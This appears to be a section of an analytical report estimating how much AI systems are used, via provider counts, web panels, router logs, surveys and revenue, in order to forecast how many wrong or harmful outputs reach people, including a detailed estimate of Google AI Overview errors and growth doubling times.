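| AI Mode | over 1 billion monthly active users | July 2026 | people shown an output |
| Ask YouTube | more than 140 million users "engaged with" it in a month | June 2026 | unclear |
| Circle to Search | "available on over 580 million Android devices" | February 2026 | access, in devices |
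| Gemini Enterprise | over 8 million paid seats | February 2026 | access |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million paid seats | January 2026 | access |

Ask YouTube answers questions about the video a person is watching. "Engaged with" could mean that someone typed a question or only that they opened the panel.

The number of Copilot seats is a poor basis for forecasting how many harmful answers Copilot will give. If 30% of the 15 million people with a seat use it in a week and get 20 answers each, Copilot produces 90 million answers. If 80% use it and get 50 each, it produces 600 million. At one harmful answer per million, we would expect 90 a week in the first case and 600 in the second. Microsoft's figure of 150 million monthly Copilot users doesn't narrow this range, because it includes people who use the free assistant in Windows.

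The number of people who use a product with a built-in AI feature is only an upper limit on the number who use the feature. Thurrott lists Gmail, Chrome and Android among Google's products with over three billion users each. Google has put Gemini into all three, but those totals include people who never open it or whose plan or country doesn't include it. Apple said in January 2026 that people were actively using more than 2.5 billion of its devices. Far fewer can run Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, because it needs fairly recent hardware, such as an iPhone 15 Pro or later.

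Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, and its figure of a billion monthly users dates from October 2025. In a 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 14% of US adults said they had used Meta AI and 17% said they had used Microsoft Copilot, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Meta may count someone as a user because they typed a question into WhatsApp's search bar and got an AI answer, but the same person may tell Pew that they have never used Meta's assistant.

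### How many summaries Google shows in a day

Google hasn't said how many AI Overviews it shows, but we can estimate the number:

summaries per day = searches per day × share of searches that trigger a summary

Google wrote in March 2025 that it sees "more than 5 trillion searches on Google annually", or more than 13.7 billion a day. A year later, Daily Tribune (2026) still reported about five trillion. The true number is probably higher by now, because Pichai said in October 2026 that searches were growing faster than in any of the previous five years, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Google also rarely updates this total. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) notes that the previous official minimum, two trillion, had stood since 2016. It also cites an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion by the search analyst Rand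 Fishkin.

Measurements of the share vary much more:

| Who measured, and when | Share with a summary | Summaries per day at 5 trillion searches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | 13.7% | 1.9 billion |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 18% | 2.5 billion |
| Similarweb, July 2026 | 43% | 5.9 billion |
| Semrush, July 2026 | 48% | 6.6 billion |

Pew's figure of 18% comes from about 69,000 searches by 900 American Google users, as reported in Techmeme's *Survey of 900 US Google users*. It reflects what real people searched for, but it is more than a year old. The two newest figures come from companies that sell search data and appear in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). A year earlier, the same site reported shares of 13% to 20%. Pew's figure falls within that range, which is some reason to trust the companies'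 newer figures.

Xu and colleagues found that a much smaller share of searches triggered a summary, because of the searches they chose. Their software entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days, from a browser in Virginia with no search history. More than half of the queries were about sport, and many were only a name. Two-word queries triggered a summary 3.4% of the time. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for all others. The share among everyday searches therefore depends on how often people type full questions.

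A share measured in July may also be too low for December. Southern's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026) reports that Google began showing summaries on most searches for big brand names in late September. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) puts the share among the brand names it tracks at about 27% for most of the month, 90.5% on 27 September and above 80% afterwards. If a quarter of all searches are for brand names, a rise from 27% to 80% would add 13 percentage points to the overall share. That would raise Similarweb's 43% to 56%, or 9 billion summaries a day if Fishkin's search total is right.

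We estimate that Google shows about 6 billion summaries a day, with a range of 2 to 9 billion. That is more than our middle estimate of 4.4 billion daily messages to ChatGPT. It also fits Google's user count, since 6 billion a day across 2.5 billion monthly users is 2.4 summaries per person per day. The low end is possible because the trackers' shares may describe mainly American searches, while Google's total covers the world.

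Conversations in AI Mode make Google's yearly search total harder to interpret. According to GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, Google's reporting tool for website owners counts each follow-up question as a new query and doesn't label it, so the logs of 155 sites contain "searches" such as "yes please". If Google counts its yearly total in the same way, one conversation with five questions adds five searches. Each of them gets an AI answer that isn't covered by the trackers' share for AI Overviews.

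### How many of the summaries are wrong

The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. It found that 85% of answers were correct in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after a change to Gemini 3. At 6 billion summaries a day, a 9% error rate gives 540 million wrong answers a day, and the range of 2 to 9 billion summaries gives 180 to 810 million.

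Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimated 616 million wrong answers a day by assuming that half of all searches show a summary. The *Times* article, quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, applied the error rate to all five trillion searches a year, which gives 51 million errors an hour. Only searches that show a summary can produce these errors, so the hourly figure should be about 23 million if 45% of searches show one, and 9 million if the share is still the 18% that Pew measured.

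The 9% error rate is a weak point in all these forecasts. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times* explains that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than most things people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers, and Google objected that the test contains errors and doesn't reflect real searches. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 2%, there would be 120 million wrong summaries a day.

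Google has also changed its models since the test. Search Engine Roundtable listed Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model in AI Mode in September, and Rijo reports that paying subscribers can use Gemini 4 Argon there. Two people asking the same question may therefore get answers from different models with different error rates. The error rate of a model alone would not help estimate the error rate in search, since Google's own tests found Gemini 3 wrong on 28% of questions without a search engine.

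Xu and colleagues split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims, about 13 per summary, and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages Google cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, gave conflicting support for 1.4%, and contained nothing on the point for 7.0%. In total, 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and disagreed with two.

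These definitions of failure lead to very different totals at 6 billion summaries a day:

| What counts as a failure | Measured rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a test question | 9% of answers | 540 million answers |
| A correct answer that the linked pages don't fully support | 51% of answers | 3.1 billion answers |
| A claim that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% of claims | 2.1 billion claims |
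| A claim without proper support in the cited pages | 11.0% of claims | 8.7 billion claims |

The second row combines two of Oumi's results, that 91% of answers were correct and that 56% of those correct answers lacked full support. A claim contradicted by its cited page may still be true, because the page can be wrong, and an unsupported claim may be common knowledge. If contradicted claims were spread randomly across summaries, about 30% of summaries would contain at least one, but the share would be lower if the claims were clustered.

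To forecast failures on one topic, we need the share of searches on that topic that show a summary. In the trending queries, summaries appeared on 26.6% of health searches and 7.5% of political ones. Using the 13.7% average for both would roughly halve the forecast of wrong health summaries and nearly double the forecast of wrong political ones.

### Summaries that nobody reads

People can scroll past a summary without reading it. In the February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% of US adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. If those who don't read them see as many as everyone else, at least 1.8 billion of the 6 billion daily summaries go unread. Some of the rest also go unread, because people who read summaries only occasionally could answer yes.

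Google shortens long summaries until the user clicks "Show more", so even an interested reader may see only part of the text. The software that Xu and colleagues used always clicked "Show more", and some of the contradicted claims they counted were in text that an ordinary visitor would not have seen.

Clicks don't show whether people relied on a summary. Pew found that users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits with one. This suggests that people very rarely check the sources, but users can leave without clicking whether they believe the summary or ignore it. Many searches also ended without a click before summaries spread. In early 2026, 68% of US Google searches ended that way, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*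 (2026).

To count the outputs that people act on, researchers would need to ask users soon after a search what they had learned from it, or give some users no summaries and compare what the two groups do. Until then, anyone forecasting harm from wrong summaries has to assume what share of them people act on. If that share is one in ten, 540 million wrong summaries a day lead to 54 million mistaken beliefs or decisions, most of them trivial.

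### Stored answers and models on the device

A search company can store an answer and show it to everyone who asks the same question. If the answer is wrong, the model has failed once, but thousands of people may see the error. We should count answers shown to measure harm to people, and answers generated to judge how reliable the model is, because a thousand copies of one answer are only one trial.

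The error rate among answers generated can differ widely from the error rate among answers shown. Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers, of which 90 are wrong. One of the 1,000 is shown 9,000 times and the others once each. Of the answers shown, 0.9% are wrong if the repeated answer is right, and 91% are wrong if it is not.

It is unclear how often Google reuses answers. Google says 15% of each day's searches are ones nobody has typed before, so at most 85% could get an answer stored from an identical earlier search. The Decoder notes that identical searches seconds apart can get different summaries, so Google doesn't always reuse them.

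Small models that run on a phone or laptop create the opposite problem, because the provider may see no use at all. Pichai reported more than 900 million downloads of Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run this way. Downloads don't measure users or answers, because one developer may download the same model fifty times, while another downloads it once and puts it into an app with a million users. If the device works offline and sends no statistics back, the company that made the model can't tell how often it has answered. It would have to survey users or collect usage counts from volunteers.

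### One company's model inside another company's product

When one company's model runs inside another's product, both can count the same request. For example, a phone assistant might handle 100 million requests a day and send 40 million of them to another company's model. If that company reports 300 million requests a day, including those 40 million, adding the two figures gives 400 million, but the true total is 360 million.

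Even when the host and the model's provider count the same use, their request numbers may differ. The assistant may call the model three times to answer one question, for example to work out what the user wants, write the answer and check it. The host would then report one request and the provider three.

The provider's count may instead miss some requests. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. Apple said its features would keep running on its devices and its own servers, so Google's API totals may not include requests made on iPhones.

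Which company's count to use depends on the failure. The host's count is the right denominator for bad advice from the phone assistant, because the host chooses the instructions, search results and filters around the model. A flaw in the model itself, such as ignoring its instructions when given a certain phrase, exposes every product that runs the model, so the total should cover all those products and count each request once. An outsider could calculate that total only if the host published how many requests it sends to each provider.

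A single company's user counts can overlap in the same way. Google's AI Overviews has 2.5 billion monthly users, and AI Mode and the Gemini app have 1 billion each. Many people use more than one of these products, so together they reach somewhere between 2.5 and 4.5 billion people a month.

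## Estimates made from outside: web traffic, app stores, model routers, surveys and revenue

When a provider doesn't publish a usage count, or publishes one in the wrong unit, outsiders have to estimate it from what they can observe. Every method scales up a partial measurement, and each suits a different question.

| Method | What the estimator observes | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Web-traffic panel | the sites that panel members visit | how many people use a chatbot in a browser |
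| Network data | lookups of a service's internet address | whether a service is overtaking another |
| App-store and device data | download ranks, and the apps that panel members open | how many people use a mobile app in a month |
| Model router | every request that passes through it | how long requests are, and which models developers choose |
| Survey | people's own answers | what share of a population uses AI |
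| Revenue | what customers paid | roughly how much paid use there was |

### Browsers, networks and phones

Similarweb estimates website traffic from the browsing records of a panel of people whose browsers or apps report the sites they visit. It also uses statistics that site owners share, and scales the result up to the whole population. Suppose a country has 50 million internet users and 100,000 of them are in the panel. If 30,000 panel members open a chatbot's site in a month, the estimate is 15 million visitors.

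An estimate of 15 million chatbot users from a web panel is right only if panel members resemble everyone else. If they are 1.5 times as likely to use chatbots, the true number is 10 million. Analysts can correct for age or country using census data, but censuses don't measure how much people like trying new software. A web panel also leaves out mobile apps and requests through an API. Visits are a poor substitute for messages because one visit may contain one message or fifty.

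Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's internet traffic, ranks AI services on its site Cloudflare Radar by how often devices ask its public directory service for each service's internet address. A device remembers the address for a while, so one lookup can come before a single message or an hour of conversation. An app may also look up the address when nobody is using it. The rankings can show that one service has overtaken another, but we can't turn them into numbers of users or messages.

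Estimates based on address lookups can also credit use to the wrong company. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its software contacts Amazon's address, so a count of lookups for Anthropic's address misses that use.

Sensor Tower estimates how much people use mobile apps. App stores rank the most downloaded apps, and some developers share their true download numbers, so analysts can compare the two to estimate how many downloads each rank represents. Downloads don't show who still uses an app, so the number of active users has to be estimated from a panel of devices. Estimates are weakest where the app comes preinstalled or where people use many different app stores, as Android users in China do.

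In May 2026 Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had over 1.1 billion monthly users, which is compatible with OpenAI's weekly counts. Those were 0.9 billion in late February and 1.0 billion in mid-August, so the weekly count was probably about 0.95 billion in May. A monthly count can't be lower than a weekly one, and Sensor Tower's estimate is 16% higher. This is only weak support for the estimate, because any figure from 0.95 billion to about 4 billion would also be compatible.

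Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May, 26% below the 900 million that Google announced. Google may count people who call up Gemini with a button on an Android phone, while a panel that measures use of the open app could miss them. If Sensor Tower underestimated ChatGPT by the same proportion, ChatGPT had about 1.5 billion monthly users in May.

The ChatGPT comparison also gives a way to estimate weekly users of Claude, for which Anthropic has published no count. OpenAI's weekly figure was about 0.86 of Sensor Tower's monthly estimate:

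0.86 × 245 million = about 210 million weekly Claude users in May 2026

This works even if Sensor Tower's estimates are too low, as long as they are too low by the same proportion for both products. It also assumes that Claude's users come back as often as ChatGPT's. If they come back less often, 210 million is too high.

### A router's records

A model router can record every request that passes through it, so it doesn't need a panel. In August, when it announced that it was joining the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) reported that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) put the volume at 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, an average of 30 trillion a day.

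For the week to 15 November, DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* gave 211 trillion tokens, while Yicai Global's figures imply 194 trillion. We can use about 210 trillion for mid-November, with an uncertainty of roughly 10%.

Google's APIs were processing about 46 trillion tokens a day in late October, so OpenRouter's volume is about 65% of Google's. Adding the two would count some requests twice, because OpenRouter passes some on to Google's models.

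*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, is the most detailed account of this traffic. It draws on records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Each record contains the time, the model, the number of input and output tokens, whether the user cancelled the request and whether the model called a tool. The team had no access to the text.

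For failure rates, the study's most useful result is the average length of a request, which Google has not published for its APIs. Input grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and output from about 150 to 400, including hidden reasoning. A separate calculation in the study puts the average total at over 5,400. If requests to Google's APIs have the same average length, 46 trillion tokens a day come to

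46 trillion ÷ 6,400 = 7.2 billion requests, or 46 trillion ÷ 5,400 = 8.5 billion

These averages are a year old, and agents have probably made requests longer since. Programming requests on OpenRouter already often exceeded 20,000 input tokens in 2025. If requests averaged 20,000 tokens, Google's APIs would handle 2.3 billion a day. A range of 2 to 9 billion is still much narrower than the hundredfold range we get by assuming an average anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens.

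In the study, about 6% of tokens were output (400 out of 6,400). At that share, Google's APIs would produce about 2.9 trillion output tokens a day. One invented quotation per 100,000 output tokens would then mean about 29 million invented quotations a day.

Programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50% late that year. Its share of requests must be much smaller. If programming requests average 20,000 tokens, all requests average 6,000, and programming makes up half of the tokens, then it accounts for only about 15% of requests. Most of the opportunities for a failure that can occur once per request would therefore be outside programming.

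The topic categories are less reliable than the token counts. OpenRouter's software sorts only about 0.25% of requests by topic, all from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. Hospitals and law firms may well refuse, which would make health and legal requests look rarer than they are. The software also reads only the first 1,000 characters of the input, which in many applications are standing instructions that stay the same whatever the user asks.

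### Who uses a router

People use routers to compare models, to switch when one provider has an outage, or to pay a single bill. These needs are much more common among developers and small software companies than among office workers or people chatting on their phones. A large company that buys from one provider can negotiate its own price and has less reason to use a router.

Dividing 30 trillion tokens a day by 10 million accounts gives 3 million tokens per account, nearly as many as an agent processes in a 50-step task. Many accounts will be idle, so the active ones average far more. An account can also belong to a company whose app has thousands of users. OpenRouter's home page advertises both more than 10 million users and 4.2 million users of the apps that run on it.

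OpenRouter's mix of models is also unusual. Its *LLM Rankings* orders models by the tokens they process, and in the week to 22 November, six of the top nine were Chinese. These six processed 111 trillion tokens, and the other three, all American, processed 19 trillion, according to 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. One version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 65 trillion, almost a third of all OpenRouter's traffic. Customers still spent most of their money on American models.

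Price explains part of this. DoNews reports that the volume of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, another Chinese model, fell by a third in the week to 15 November, the second week it had declined since a free offer ended. Two free models from Nvidia were among the top 15 that week. A developer who moves a large job to a free model for two weeks can change the rankings, although the job would have run on some model anyway.

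The limitations that Aubakirova and colleagues list make it hard to accept their description of OpenRouter as "a representative lens" on the use of language models. The data leave out companies' internal systems and models that people run on their own computers, and 83% of the tokens are in English. 刘 adds that the rankings exclude the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and consumer apps, which is where most people use AI.

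Router data are best for studying the characteristics of API traffic, such as the length of requests, but are a poor guide to market shares. They could also help measure agent activity, because OpenRouter's records show which requests ended in a tool call. The study charts these requests' share of all tokens but doesn't give their number, which would be a more direct count of agent actions.

### Asking people

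Surveys count people instead of accounts, and they can include use that no company can measure, such as a model running on someone's own laptop. A pollster asks a sample of adults whether they use AI and multiplies the share who do by the population. Pew Research Center does this for the United States, and the research group Epoch AI also publishes polling data on AI use. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, asks people in dozens of countries about using chatbots to get news.

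Survey results depend strongly on how the question is worded. Someone who tried Copilot once in 2024 would answer yes to "Have you ever used Copilot?" but no to "Did you use it in the past week?" Only answers to the second question can be compared with a weekly user count. Surveys of adults also miss teenagers, and people who don't realise that a search summary comes from an AI model may say they don't use AI.

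Small shares are hard to measure. The market research firm EMARKETER forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If a random survey of 1,000 people found 5.4%, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.054 × 0.946 ÷ 1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

The true share could then be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.8%. Among 270 million adults, that is 11 to 18 million people.

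A survey can measure failures and use in the same people. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people surveyed used a chatbot last week, and 90 of those users noticed a wrong answer. Then 15% of users noticed a wrong answer that week, a rate we can calculate without any company's data. The rate covers only errors that people noticed and remembered. The method also works only for common failures, since a survey of 1,000 people would usually miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

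### From revenue to tokens

A company must file a prospectus describing its finances before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its first, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a week later added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), neither filing gives the number of tokens that Claude processed for customers, or the revenue or cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US securities regulator to require these figures, as it already requires oil companies to report how many barrels they produce and at what average price.

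The filing does contain several facts that bear on use:

- More than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.
- People who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, as Rijo reports.
- Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.
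- Between 5% and 7% of this year's revenue came from customers that Anthropic later found were breaking its usage policies.

We can estimate the number of tokens by dividing revenue by the average price per token. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

| Assumed average price per million tokens | Tokens in the half-year | Tokens per day |
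|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.6 quadrillion | 9 trillion |
| $3 | 5.4 quadrillion | 30 trillion |
| $1 | 16.3 quadrillion | 90 trillion |

At $3 per million tokens, Claude would have processed about as many tokens a day in the first half of the year as Google's APIs did in May (27 trillion). Because Anthropic was growing fast, a half-year average can differ greatly from usage at any given time. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At the same price, that is 62 trillion tokens a day, double the first-half average.

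The main difficulty is the price. Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The average price then depends on what the customer is doing:

| Request | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question in a chat | 2,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.0225 | $9.00 |
| One step of a coding agent | 9,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 | $0.115 | $1.15 |

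Both customers pay the same listed prices, but the chat customer pays nearly eight times as much per token. The average price per token across all customers therefore depends on what share of the work comes from agents, a share Anthropic doesn't publish.

Actual bills suggest that $3 per million tokens is too high for API use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers paid about $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, after caching. At that price, $16.3 billion would buy 8.4 quadrillion tokens. Peter Steinberger's 100 Codex agents, running on OpenAI's models, cost about $2.16 per million tokens, and would have cost $0.50 without the faster mode. But Anthropic also sells more expensive models than Sonnet, which would raise the average price.

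Subscriptions further weaken the link between revenue and tokens. On a $20 monthly plan, a person who uses one million tokens pays $20 per million, while a person who uses 100 million pays 20 cents per million. Discounts have a similar effect. If the five largest customers paid half of everyone else's price, their 25% of revenue would represent 40% of the tokens, and a token total estimated at the full price would be 20% too low.

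Revenue also excludes unpaid use, such as the free version of Claude, work by Anthropic's own staff and the company's evaluations. Many of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for unauthorised access came from evaluations and training runs.

Prices also change over time. On OpenRouter, paid token use rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026 while spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token therefore fell by 83%, so dividing November's spending by January's price would give less than a fifth of the true number of tokens. EconoTimes doesn't name its source for these figures. The average probably fell because customers moved to cheaper models, so we shouldn't apply the same fall to Anthropic, whose customers have by definition stayed with Claude.

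### From revenue to requests

To estimate the number of requests, it is better to divide revenue by the cost of one request than to estimate tokens first. Long requests usually cost less per token because most of their text is cached, so the cost of a request varies less than its length. In the table above, the agent's step is 40 times as long as the chat question but costs only about five times as much.

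$16.3 billion pays for about 4 billion requests a day over the half-year at $0.0225 per request, or about 780 million at $0.115. Steinberger's agents cost 17 cents per request with the faster mode and about 4 cents without it, which would give 530 million and 2.3 billion requests a day. Claude may therefore have handled between half a billion and 4 billion paid requests a day in the first half of 2026. At one failure per million requests, that is 500 to 4,000 failures a day.

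This estimate treats all revenue as if customers paid by the request. Subscribers who use less than they pay for make it too high, and subscribers who use more make it too low. The method also can't track the number of tasks from one model version to the next, because the cost per task can change. If that cost falls by 40%, as Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5, the same revenue pays for two-thirds more tasks.

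Revenue can also be used to estimate how much of a provider's use comes from customers who break its rules. Such customers accounted for 5% to 7% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or $0.8 to $1.1 billion. If they used Claude like everyone else, they sent 5% to 7% of paid requests. That doesn't mean 5% to 7% of requests were harmful, because some of these customers may have broken a rule about reselling access, and a customer who breaks a rule once can also send millions of ordinary requests. The share could be higher by now, since Anthropic can count only the customers it has caught.

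### Where the estimates agree

We can compare outside estimates from different methods by setting ChatGPT's use to 100 in each of them.

| Estimate | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, monthly users worldwide, May 2026 | 100 | 60 | 22 |
| EMARKETER, forecast of American users in 2026 | 100 | 75 | 15 |
| Comscore, American prompts, June 2026 | 100 | 60 | |

All three estimates put Gemini's users at 60% to 75% of ChatGPT's. The official figures are compatible with this. In October, Gemini had one billion monthly users and ChatGPT had at least 1.2 billion, its weekly count, so Gemini had at most 83% as many. For Claude, the first two estimates are further apart. EMARKETER's ratio would give about 140 million weekly users worldwide in May, if Claude is as popular relative to ChatGPT in other countries as it is in the United States. Sensor Tower's ratio would give 210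 million. This range is good enough for a rough forecast of harms per person.

Similarweb's estimate that Claude's mobile app had 157 million monthly users in August may also be consistent with Sensor Tower's 245 million. If Sensor Tower's figure included people who used Claude only in a browser or on a computer, and use didn't fall between May and August, there were at least 88 million such people. That seems plausible for a product that many people use at work.

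Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence if the firms producing them are not independent. A firm that adjusts its model whenever a company announces an official number will be close to the next announcement too, even if its panel is poor. Estimates are most convincing when they come from different kinds of data. For example, software development accounts for about half of API activity in both Anthropic's sample of tool calls and OpenRouter's token records, although the two sources cover different customers, count different things and sort them with different software.

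The methods differ most in which company's models they rank first. ChatGPT leads all three estimates in the table, while DeepSeek's models process the most tokens on OpenRouter. User estimates are a good starting point for judging how many people a chatbot might mislead. OpenRouter's rankings are more useful for a flaw in code that developers build on a cheap model, though they cover only part of the market.

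## How fast each count is growing

If the failure rate stays the same, the number of failures grows as fast as the exposure. A forecast that uses an old count is therefore too low, and the faster the count grows, the sooner it goes out of date. The clearest way to compare growth is the doubling time, which is how long a count takes to double if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month:

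growth factor = later count ÷ earlier count

doubling time = months between the counts × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

Google's APIs were processing 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later. The growth factor is 32 ÷ 7 = 4.6, and the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 4.6, or about 5.5 months.

| Count | Earlier | Later | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
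| ChatGPT weekly users | 800 million, October 2025 | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | 1.5 | 20 months |
| Gemini app monthly users | 650 million, October 2025 | 1 billion, October 2026 | 1.5 | 19 months |
| Google API tokens a minute | 7 billion, October 2025 | nearly 32 billion, October 2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months |
| Tokens a month, all Google products | 480 trillion, May 2025 | 3.2 quadrillion, May 2026 | 6.7 | 4.4 months |
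| OpenAI API tokens a minute | 6 billion, October 2025 | 15 billion, March 2026 | 2.5 | 4.4 months |
| Codex weekly users | 0.6 million, January 2026 | 5 million, June 2026 | 8.3 | 1.6 months |

A user count from last spring may still be good enough for a rough forecast, but a token count from then is probably too low by a factor of two or more.

### The dated series

All the ChatGPT figures below come from OpenAI. The first is from chief executive Sam Altman's October 2025 keynote, as transcribed on Coconote. The March 2025 figure appears in Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. OpenAI (2025) gave the October figure on its conference page.

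| Date | ChatGPT weekly users | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | 7 months |
| Early August 2025 | 700 million | 8.5 months |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | 11 months |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 28 months |
| Mid-August 2026 | 1.0 billion | 37 months |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 5.6 months |

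Growth slowed for more than a year and then appeared to speed up sharply. The last figure is from OpenAI's recap of its developer conference, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026).

Google's API token count has grown much more steadily. Rijo lists 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025, then over 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion for the next four quarters. Growth seems to jump from 43% in one quarter to 60% in the next, but if "over 10 billion" meant 11 billion, the rates would be 57% and 45%. The published numbers are close to steady growth of 46% a quarter, which would give 10.2, 15.0, 21.9 and 32 billion.

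OpenAI's API handled about 300 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025, a doubling time of 5.3 months. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported a rate of over 15 billion tokens a minute.

For Codex, the products that OpenAI counts changed in July 2026, so we can calculate doubling times only within each half of the series.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Doubling time since the previous row |
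|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about 0.6 million | Codex | |
| 31 March | over 2 million | Codex | 1.7 months |
| Mid-April | 4 million | Codex | 0.5 months |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | 4.9 months |
| 16 July | over 9 million (period not stated) | Codex and ChatGPT Work | |
| About 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 1.0 months |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 1.6 months |
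| Mid-October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 2.7 months |

The mid-April figure comes from NeuronFeed's *OpenAI ships ChatGPT Images 2.0 and builds always-on agent platform* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The October figure comes from 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), which cites the news site Every.

Codex probably didn't double its users in the first half of April. NeuronFeed reports 3 million users two weeks before the mid-April count, so the "over 2 million" of 31 March was probably close to 3 million. That would also explain OpenAI's statement on 31 March that Codex had grown fivefold in three months. A fivefold rise to nearly 3 million implies nearly 0.6 million users at the end of December, which matches the January figure in 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), whereas a rise to exactly 2 million implies only 0.4 million.

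### Why tokens grow faster than users

A token total can grow because more people use AI, because each person gives it more tasks, because each task takes more steps, or because each step involves more text. Multiplying these factors gives the total:

growth in tokens = growth in people × growth in tasks per person × growth in steps per task × growth in tokens per step

Suppose that over a year the number of people grows by 50%, tasks per person by 20%, and both steps per task and tokens per step by 60%. Then

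1.5 × 1.2 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 4.6

That happens to equal the growth in Google's API tokens, although Google hasn't published any of the four factors. The increase is 361%, whereas adding the percentages would give 190%.

In this example, if failure rates stayed the same, the number of tasks the model misunderstood would rise 1.8-fold (1.5 × 1.2), wrong tool calls 2.9-fold, and errors that can occur anywhere in a text 4.6-fold. Forecasting misunderstood tasks from token growth would give about 2.5 times the correct number.

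ChatGPT's user count grew 1.5-fold in the year to September. OpenAI found 50% more messages a day after six months, which suggests growth in tasks per person. OpenRouter's average request grew roughly fourfold, which suggests growth in tokens per step.

Tasks are also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues found that 35.4% of Codex users on personal plans sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026 the share was 70.2%. Among the heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, agents' daily running time rose by about 50% on personal plans and 25% on business plans during the period studied, and by nearly 88% among OpenAI's own employees from 7 April to mid-June.

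Growth in use per person is easiest to see inside OpenAI. The median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The doubling times are about 2 months for legal staff and 1.3 months for researchers. Because these are medians per person, hiring can't directly explain the growth. Johnston and colleagues conclude that counts of users and messages may become less informative as agents spread.

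### Errors in reading growth

Companies often announce a user count when it passes a round number and then repeat it for months. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion ChatGPT users on 29 September, 2 November and 2 December. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) covered the November statement under a headline saying that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months, although OpenAI had reported the same total five weeks earlier.

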